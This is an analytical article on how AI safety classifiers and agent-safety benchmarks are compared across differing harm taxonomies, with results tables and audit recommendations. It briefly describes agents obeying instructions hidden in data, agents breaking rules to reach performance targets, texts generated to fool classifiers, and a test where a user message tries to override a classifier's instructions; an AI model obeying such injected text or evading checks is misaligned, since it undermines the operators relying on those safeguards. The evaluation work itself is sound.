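| One-to-many | Llama Guard 4: violent crimes | Physical violence, and illegal misconduct | A flag doesn't show which one the classifier found |
| Partial overlap | Llama Guard 4: defamation | Insults | Most insults aren't false statements of fact |
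| No match | Llama Guard 4: intellectual property | None | The benchmark can't test this category |

Matched categories can still cover different content. Chua and colleagues matched several classifiers' hate categories to the one in RabakBench, which follows Singapore's list of protected traits. That list doesn't include sexuality, so a slur against gay people counts as an insult in RabakBench but would be hate speech in a taxonomy that protects sexual orientation.

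A poor match can make a classifier look worse than it is. The table shows F1 scores for insults in Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore.

| Classifier | Category matched to "insults" | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | 1.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Defamation | 3.1 |
| ShieldGemma | Harassment | 2.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Harassment | 51.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | RabakBench's own definition | 68.0 |

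The Llama Guard scores are weak evidence of how well those models detect defamation, because few insults are defamatory. But the crosswalk can't explain every low score, because ShieldGemma and OpenAI Moderation both have a harassment category and their scores still differ by 49 points.

### RabakBench's results for 13 classifiers

RabakBench has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and "all other misconduct". A text can belong to several. The benchmark contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

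Chua and colleagues left out classifier categories that RabakBench lacks, such as intellectual property. Because many classifiers don't report categories, the main results are binary. A classifier gets credit if it flags a harmful text under any category that has a match. This avoids penalizing a classifier that calls an insult hate speech, but the taxonomy can still affect the score. One of RabakBench's examples of misconduct is a question about how to record someone secretly. Llama Guard 4 could reasonably flag it under privacy, but privacy has no match in the crosswalk, so under a strict reading of the rule the flag would count as a miss. A flag from WildGuard would count as correct because WildGuard has no categories.

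The exclusions also work in only one direction. In the crosswalk, Google's Perspective API, a service for scoring toxic comments, has no category matched to self-harm or sexual content. Chua and colleagues don't describe removing texts about these topics from its test, so its score reflects missing category matches as well as classification errors.

The table gives F1 for six of the 13 classifiers.

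| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

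The texts' labels and each classifier's crosswalk are the same in all four languages, so the taxonomy can't explain why WildGuard's score falls from 79 in Singlish to 2 in Tamil. Translation quality may explain a little of the drop, since reviewers gave the Tamil translations an average of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for Chinese and 4.1 for Malay. But Qwen3Guard scored 83 on the same Tamil texts. An auditor who saw only scores averaged across languages might attribute WildGuard's language problem to its lack of categories.

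Two features of the test make its rankings harder to interpret. First, 77% of the texts are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any classifier's average. F1 alone therefore doesn't show how well the classifiers recognize harmless text. Second, language models wrote 293 of the original texts to fool existing classifiers, and Chua and colleagues kept the ones that succeeded. Four of the five classifiers they attacked, including Bedrock and Llama Guard 3, are among the 13 in the results. The other nine didn't face texts selected for fooling them.

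Three language models labeled the texts by majority vote. Each model agreed with the consensus of human experts at a kappa between 0.68 and 0.72. These figures measure the quality of the labels, not of the crosswalk. Chua and colleagues expect some imprecision in the crosswalk because the taxonomies differ in definitions, granularity and scope. They consider the binary scores coarser but more reliable for comparing classifiers.

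### Which classifier is better if copyright doesn't count?

Leaving out a category can change which classifier ranks first. Suppose a benchmark has 60 harmful prompts about violence, 25 about fraud and 15 about copyright. Of two classifiers, A and B, only B has a copyright category.

| | Violence (60) | Fraud (25) | Copyright (15) | All prompts | Without copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 55 | 20 | 0 | 75% | 88% |
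| Classifier B | 50 | 21 | 12 | 83% | 84% |

Classifier B leads on the full benchmark, but classifier A leads once the auditor drops copyright. Both results are correct, so an auditor who reports only one is deciding for readers whether copyright should count. A publisher that needs to block copyright violations should look at the full-benchmark result, and a company that doesn't care about copyright should look at the result without it.

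A's lead without copyright also depends on the mix of the remaining prompts. A catches more violence and B catches slightly more fraud, so B would lead again if violence made up less than about a third of those prompts. A leads by only four prompts out of 85, which could easily be chance.

### How two 2026 comparisons dealt with the problem

Harsh and colleagues changed the test data, keeping only items that fit the eight safety subcategories they had defined within a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They dropped most of HarmBench, about half of StrongREJECT (another set of harmful requests) and more than half of BeaverTails. The discarded material included terrorism, weapons, financial crime and privacy violations. All the classifiers were then tested on the same items, but those with categories for the discarded harms got no credit for detecting them.

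They also had to convert each classifier's output to "safe" or "unsafe". Intel's PoliteGuard classifies politeness rather than safety, and they counted "impolite" as unsafe. PoliteGuard ranked ninth by recall (59%), ahead of Llama Guard 4 (33%). It caught 84% of harassment and 40% of violence, while Llama Guard 4, which has no harassment category, caught 19% of harassment and 81% of violence. Their order therefore depends on how much of each harm the test contains, as with classifiers A and B. Recall also overstates how well PoliteGuard performed, since its accuracy was 53% and calling every item unsafe would have given 55%.

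*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tested classifiers on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Classifiers with a built-in taxonomy used it unchanged, and the company gave a broad policy to those that expect a written one. The company then reduced each output to "safe" or "unsafe" and compared it with the dataset's label.

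This tests the products much as customers would use them, but it counts some policy differences as errors. For example, the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard treats a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as safe. If a dataset's labelers considered such a request harmful, a classifier that followed the policy perfectly would be scored as wrong.

Artificial Analysis published every prompt it used, and the policies in them differ. The policy for Granite Guardian mentions jailbreak attempts, but the one for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't. ShieldGemma's mentions fraud and cyber abuse, which are outside its four standard categories, but omits sexual content, which is one of the four. If ShieldGemma didn't flag a sexual prompt that a dataset labeled harmful, the wording of the policy could be the reason.

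The ranking also depends on how the datasets are weighted. ToxicChat supplied 70% of the prompts but accounts for a third of the overall score, because Artificial Analysis averaged the three datasets' F1 scores equally. NVIDIA, whose classifiers were among those tested, was a partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

### Safety rankings for AI agents

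Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested whether different benchmarks rank the same models in the same order. They studied AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions, instead of safety classifiers. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
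- ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a performance target.

They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the models' total ranks are all equal. For m rankings of n models without ties,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which is no better than chance. Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25.

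Some models' rankings reversed sharply between AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 had the worst unsafe score on AgentHarm, 0.74, but the best result on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of 0.04 on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded.

This doesn't show that different taxonomies cause different rankings. The benchmarks cover different risks, and an agent that refuses harmful requests from users may still obey instructions hidden in an email. With only 11 models and four benchmarks, W had to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed moderate agreement. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models tied at zero, which leaves almost no ranking to compare. Many AgentHarm scores were too close to tell apart with only 50 tasks per model.

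Rankings were much more consistent within AgentDojo. Correlations between the rankings from four of its simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel service, ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Models can therefore keep a stable order when the risk and the method stay the same. An auditor shouldn't expect that order to hold for a different harm, even with a perfect crosswalk.

### How reliably do people match medical categories?

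Crosswalks depend on human judgment, and medical researchers have measured how often two people make the same match. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, a physician and a health informatics specialist separately matched 972 disease categories to SNOMED CT. They divided the categories at random into three sets and added new rules after each of the first two. They chose the same concept for 69% of the categories in the first set and 83% in the third.

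The extra rules probably helped, but the coders also had more practice by the third set. That set contained fewer of the difficult combined categories too, but this would explain only about one percentage point of the gain.

The categories that caused trouble have close parallels in harm taxonomies:

| Type of category | Medical example | Result | Parallel in harm taxonomies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions combined | Nutritional deficiency, unspecified (20 ICD-10 categories) | 68% agreement, compared with 82% for single categories | "Hate and defamation" |
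| Reason for a visit, not a disease | A person asking for an explanation of test results | 23% agreement | "Needs Caution" |
| Residual category | Other specified general symptoms and signs | No suitable counterpart | "All other misconduct" |

Catch-all categories are hard to match across taxonomies because their contents depend on which other categories each taxonomy names. In RabakBench, no classifier had an F1 above 41 in Singlish for illegal misconduct, a catch-all category, whereas the best scores for hate and violence were above 70. The mapping between taxonomies isn't the only cause of the low scores, because gpt-oss-safeguard used RabakBench's own definitions and still scored 36.

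Two taxonomies can cover the same subject and still have many categories that don't match. Bodenreider, in *Using SNOMED CT in combination with MedDRA*, looked for matches through a collection of medical vocabularies that links synonyms and related terms. Only 58% of MedDRA's preferred terms had a match in SNOMED CT. He also tried to find more matches by letting narrow SNOMED CT concepts use the match of a broader concept. An auditor could similarly treat "arson" as "violence" if the other taxonomy has no arson category, but could then no longer compare results for arson.

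Designers can avoid some of these gaps by building a new taxonomy from older ones. *The medical dictionary for regulatory activities (MedDRA)* lists two earlier drug safety terminologies, WHO-ART and COSTART, among MedDRA's sources. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* describes a 1990s study in which Brown and colleagues coded side effects from clinical trials with both MedDRA and COSTART. MedDRA had an exact or acceptable term for 90% of the side effects, and COSTART for 62%. Because MedDRA included all of COSTART, it could be more detailed without losing the older terms.

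The same review supports comparing results at a broad level. In a pilot study, two coders assigned different preferred terms to 12% of 260 side effects, but differed on only about 5% at a higher level of MedDRA. But agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. A medical committee found errors in 8% of the cases the coders had considered easy.

These findings apply well to making a crosswalk, since people in both fields compare written definitions. They suggest that auditors should write matching rules, have two people apply them, and expect disagreement over combined and residual categories. But an auditor can also run both classifiers on the same prompts, while a medical researcher may have only the old codes to work with. If one classifier flags most insults under "hate" and the other under "harassment", the auditor will see this in the results even if it isn't clear from the definitions. Giving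 every classifier the same written policy would avoid some of the matching, provided the classifiers follow it.

### A shared standard or local categories?

Auditors wouldn't need crosswalks if every developer used the same taxonomy, which is one reason Cruz Filho and colleagues give for basing their seven categories on the AILuminate hazards. They argue that verdicts based on a custom taxonomy can't be compared across systems. They also say they couldn't compare their classifiers directly with ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or WildGuard because the taxonomies differ, although they could still have compared safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

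Their own categories show how a developer can adapt a standard and still convert results back to it. For comparisons, they expand each category into its original hazards, a conversion they call "lossy but consistent". For example, a flag for physical harm becomes a flag for both violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Everyone who uses the table gets the same result but can't tell which of the two hazards the classifier detected. They also added a category for leaks of confidential company information, which AILuminate doesn't cover, so a comparison limited to AILuminate would leave it out.

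An auditor who wanted to combine results from several safety benchmarks would need to convert them to a shared taxonomy, as medical researchers have done with side effects. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* describes combining data from many trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The trials had recorded side effects in many different coding formats, so the researchers converted all the records to MedDRA, a standard medical terminology. They could then examine any type of side effect across all the trials.

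The argument for local categories is that harm depends partly on law and culture. RabakBench defines illegal activity by Singapore's laws and follows local rules in how it treats insults about sexuality. A global standard would either override these choices or become so vague that each country could read it differently. A standard can also spread its gaps to the benchmarks that adopt it. If every benchmark used AILuminate v1.0, none would measure environmental harm.

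Abdelnasser and colleagues combine the two approaches in SalamahBench, using the MLCommons categories for compatibility and writing each of their 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. This works when the language varies but the definition of harm stays the same. It wouldn't settle a disagreement over whether a joke about religion is harmful.

The practical compromise is for each operator to block messages using local categories and publish a mapping from those categories to a shared standard for comparisons. This works best if the local categories are narrow enough for an auditor to regroup. None of these studies tests whether a shared standard makes rankings more consistent. Even classifiers with identical categories may still produce different results because of their thresholds, training data or languages.

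### What an audit report should disclose

Readers can check a comparison only if they can follow each step from a classifier's output to its final score. Many benchmarks don't publish enough for this. Li and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 agent-safety resources they catalogued lacked at least one basic detail, such as the number of tasks. An audit of safety classifiers should include the following:

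| Disclosure | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Model versions and the full definitions in each taxonomy | Whether categories with the same name cover the same harms |
| The complete crosswalk, with its rules and how often two people agreed | Whether a low score comes from a poor match |
| Excluded categories, the number of items in each, and scores with and without them | Whether the exclusions changed the ranking |
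| The exact prompt or policy given to each classifier | Whether the classifier was told to flag the harm |
| Thresholds, the treatment of labels such as "controversial", and whether flags in unmatched categories count | How each output became "safe" or "unsafe" |
| The number of harmful and harmless items by category and language, and how many each classifier flagged | Whether one category or language drives the result |
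| Who labeled the items, how often they agreed, and whether any classifier helped select the items | Whether the test favors or penalizes particular classifiers |
| Margins of error and the method of averaging | Whether a lead could be chance or depends on the weighting |

The most useful addition is a file with each item's labels and every classifier's original output, including any category scores. A reader who disagrees with matching "defamation" to "insults" could then change that line of the crosswalk and recalculate the ranking. If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, the auditor can replace them with ID numbers and show the text to approved reviewers.

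## Does giving the classifier its policy at run time solve the problem?

Some classifiers read the operator's rules with each request, so they can enforce categories that their developers never planned for. An auditor can also give several of them the same definitions. Supplying rules at run time removes the limits of a fixed taxonomy only if the classifier follows them. In published tests, these classifiers often miss content that a new rule prohibits and flag content that the rules allow.

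### How a policy-reading classifier works

The classifier receives a written policy and the content to judge, and decides whether the content breaks any of the policy's rules. *YuFeng-XGuard*, from Alibaba, gives an example of an operator narrowing a category. The default "Medicine" category covers diagnoses, treatment plans and prescriptions from an unqualified source. The operator adds a rule that only text encouraging people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels belongs there. A chatbot reply that suggests a dose of blood pressure medicine should now pass, but one that recommends an unlicensed online seller should be flagged. The operator can also widen a category or write a new one, and none of these changes requires retraining the model.

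OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that older classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labeled under a policy, without ever seeing the policy itself. Changing the policy requires retraining the classifier. Llama Guard already had its taxonomy in the prompt in 2023, but some developers have more recently also trained classifiers on rules that change from one example to the next.

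### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open classifiers with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before giving a label. They follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the model receives several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy. The table also shows F1 on two public benchmarks. OpenAI adapted the general gpt-oss models to make the classifiers.

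| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI Moderation F1 | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy, because the model has to get every policy right. If errors are independent, a model would reach that score with about 86% accuracy on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't work out the accuracy for a single one. The comparison between models is more informative. Training on policies raised multi-policy accuracy by 12 to 14 points over the general models, but F1 on the public benchmarks by only 3 to 4 points.

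OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says the reasoning takes time and computing power, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

Another weakness is that the policy and the content are both text, so the content can include instructions that compete with the policy. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tries to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they classify content.

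### Training on rules that change

*SingGuard*, from Ant Group, describes a classifier for text and images that trains on the same content under different rules. The content may come with the full default taxonomy, a single rule, or a rule that the developers have reworded, widened or narrowed. They work out the correct label again each time. If a new exemption covers a previously unsafe item, that item's label changes to "safe". The classifier therefore can't succeed by memorizing which content is harmful.

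SingGuard's benchmark has 500 items for each of four cases. In the two cases where the right answer is "unsafe", the supplied rules leave out the default rules that cover the content but include a new rule that prohibits it. In the other two, none of the supplied rules applies. The table shows accuracy for SingGuard in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

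| Under the default taxonomy | Under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |

SingGuard was much better than the general model at enforcing new rules. Its recall across the first two rows was 66%, compared with the general model's 45%. Its false-positive rate across the last two rows was only about 2 points higher. It still missed 43% of the content that looked safe by default but broke a new rule.

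SingGuard also flagged 28% of the items that were harmful by default but that no supplied rule prohibited, compared with 8% of ordinary safe items. The gap for the general model was almost the same, at 26% and 6%. Models seem to learn some idea of what is harmful before any safety training, and SingGuard's varied rules didn't remove it.

The slow mode took 7.3 seconds per item and averaged 74% accuracy across the four cases. A fast mode that answers directly took 0.4 seconds per item and averaged 72%.

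YuFeng-XGuard used a similar method. A language model was told to write rules that added, widened or narrowed a category and that would either keep the original verdict or reverse it. The model then judged the content again using only the new rules, and a second model discarded judgments that didn't follow from them. The paper tested the classifier on new rules for an online shop and on changes to existing categories.

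| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | New rules: F1 | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision | Changed categories: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 84% | 99% | 0.91 | 89% | 65% | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 0.77 | 95% | 52% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 0.95 | 96% | 64% | 0.77 |

Changing an existing category was harder than adding one. About a third of YuFeng-XGuard's flags under changed categories were wrong, and gpt-oss-safeguard did no better than flagging everything would on a test with equal numbers of violations and permitted items. The low precision could come from models still flagging what a narrowed category now allows, but the published scores can't confirm this because they combine narrowed and widened categories. Qwen3-32B, a general model, had the highest F1 on both tests, but it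 is four times the size of YuFeng-XGuard and needs more computing power because it reasons before answering.

### Shieldstral's unfamiliar categories

Shieldstral answers a yes-or-no question about each text, so an operator can change the policy by changing the question. *Shieldstral* reports that none of the 73 leaves in its training taxonomy exactly matches any of the 52 leaves in its test taxonomy. For example, the training taxonomy divides hate and abuse into 15 leaves, while the test taxonomy has four. The training taxonomy divides sexual content by explicitness, and the test taxonomy divides it by consent.

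The test draws category boundaries that differ from the training taxonomy, so Shieldstral has to apply the wording of the question instead of relying on what each category usually contained in training. The test also applies the same question to harmful texts from neighboring categories, such as an assault and a kidnapping. A classifier that detects harm in general would answer "yes" to both and get one wrong. An ordinary benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts would not expose that mistake.

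Shieldstral's F1 on this test was 91.3, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times its size. Both scores are good, but F1 makes them look a little better than they are. On the developers' similar validation set, about 62% of the correct answers were "yes", so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 77.

The subjects were also mostly familiar, since 10 of the 12 broad groups in the test taxonomy have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy. The test is therefore better evidence that Shieldstral can follow a new boundary between known harms than that it can recognize a new kind of harm. It also doesn't show how Shieldstral handles overlapping categories, because each text belongs to exactly one leaf category by design.

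### Which problems remain

If a classifier follows its policy well, its operator can add an omitted harm by editing the policy. OpenAI has published ready-made policies on teen safety, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. Auditors can also give the classifier a benchmark's own definitions, as Chua and colleagues did for gpt-oss-safeguard on RabakBench, so they no longer need to match "defamation" to "insults". Crosswalks between taxonomies are still necessary for classifiers with fixed categories and for comparisons with old results.

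A vague rule is still vague when it's in the prompt. In one of YuFeng-XGuard's examples, an online shop prohibits "wildlife and hunting tools", and a user asks for marketing points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The classifier flags the request with a confidence of 0.67, on the grounds that trapping wild animals might be illegal in some places. Two human reviewers could easily disagree about whether the request breaks the rule. Most of these tests can't measure how much vagueness matters because their designers removed many unclear cases. Shieldstral discarded items that a second model couldn't answer from the fixed questions, and SingGuard and YuFeng-XGuard discarded training examples on which their models disagreed.

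The choice of policy text can change a score considerably. With a short prompt adapted from OpenAI's internal policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat. YuFeng-XGuard reports 71.0 for the same model when given the standards used to label YuFeng-XGuard's own training data. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the gap was smaller, 82.9 against 80.5. The policies differed in substance as well as wording, and other settings may have differed too. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would reword each rule without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change. Shieldstral is trained on many rewordings of its questions, which should make it less sensitive to wording, but its main experiments compare training data and methods, not wordings.

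The evidence is mixed on whether longer policies make classifiers less accurate. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, introduced DynaBench, a test of 543 dialogues with policies of up to 91 rules, many of them about business matters such as refunds. Qwen3, a general model, became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, found little decline in the accuracy of their own 8-billion-parameter classifier, which judges the actions of AI agents. It was 88.4% accurate on policies with 51 to 100 rules and 89.5% overall. In both studies, short and long policies were tested on different items, so length may not explain the results. A better test would keep the item and the relevant rule the same and add rules that don't apply. Each extra rule is another chance for a false alarm, as each extra detector is in a classifier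 with many categories.

Some classifiers hardly use the supplied policy. Feng and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3Guard the DynaBench policies as context, but it still used its fixed categories and caught only 2% of the violations. Llama Guard 3 can accept custom categories, but when Hoover and colleagues put the rules in a category called "Policy Violations", it scored an F1 of 13.1 out of 100.

YuFeng-XGuard was trained on changing rules, but it caught only 22% of the DynaBench violations in the test by Feng and colleagues. Only 48% of its flags were correct, about what random flagging would achieve. It did far better on its developers' online shop test, with an F1 of 0.91. Part of the gap may come from DynaBench's longer policies and multi-turn conversations, and from 36 invalid answers that were counted as errors. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to rely only on tests from a classifier's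 own developer.

Learned defaults can also be hard for an auditor to see. YuFeng-XGuard's standard prompt lists the names of its 28 default categories but not their definitions, which the model learned in training. An auditor who reads the whole prompt therefore still can't tell exactly which content falls under "Social Ethics".

People can also disagree about whether content breaks a written rule. Hoover and colleagues had three annotators check 743 difficult items from the DynaBench training data. Their labels agreed with the dataset's at a kappa of 0.85, which implies that about one label in 13 differed. Agreement was higher than on most of the harm datasets discussed earlier, although those figures compare labelers with each other. The team had already removed ambiguous rules by hand, which probably helped.

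### An audit with one policy for every system

An auditor could test several classifiers on one supplied policy as follows:

1. Write the policy in full, with exceptions and borderline examples, and avoid copying any developer's wording.
2. Have at least two people label every test item under that policy, and record their disagreements. Old labels may reflect different rules.
3. Give each classifier the same rules, changing only the format it requires, and check that the whole policy fits in its input.
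4. Test some items again after adding, narrowing or removing a rule, so that a classifier can't do well on its defaults alone.
5. Repeat the test with the rules reworded and in a different order.
6. Ask which rule the content broke as well as whether it broke one.

Feng and colleagues supplied the same policies to every model in their comparison, but Laya, a small decision model, accepts only 512 tokens at a time. Its software cut off part of the input in every item of the main test, so its low score doesn't show how well it follows a complete policy. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave 103 invalid answers out of 1,000, all of which the researchers counted as errors.

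The last step can reveal correct verdicts that are based on the wrong rule. In the same test, GPT-5.2 gave the right overall verdict on 76% of items but identified exactly the right set of broken rules on only 53%.

The main objection to this kind of audit is that it no longer tests the product as companies use it, since many operators install a classifier with its default categories and never write a policy. Qwen3Guard caught almost nothing on DynaBench, but *SingGuard* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of about 85 on nine ordinary benchmarks of user prompts, with "controversial" counted as unsafe. The DynaBench result alone would mislead a company that wants to block common harms, while the nine-benchmark average would mislead one that wants to stop its chatbot from promising refunds.

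A deployed system may also have several parts. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to review. Suppose a small classifier passes along 90% of the harmful messages and Safety Reasoner flags 95% of those. The whole system catches 85.5% of the harmful messages, but an audit of Safety Reasoner alone would measure 95%.

The objection is right about what a single-policy audit measures, but the audit is still worth running. An auditor can run each system twice, first with its operator's settings and then with the common policy. The first run estimates how much harm the product catches now. The second compares how well the classifiers follow the same rules, which matters most to an operator who plans to change its policy.
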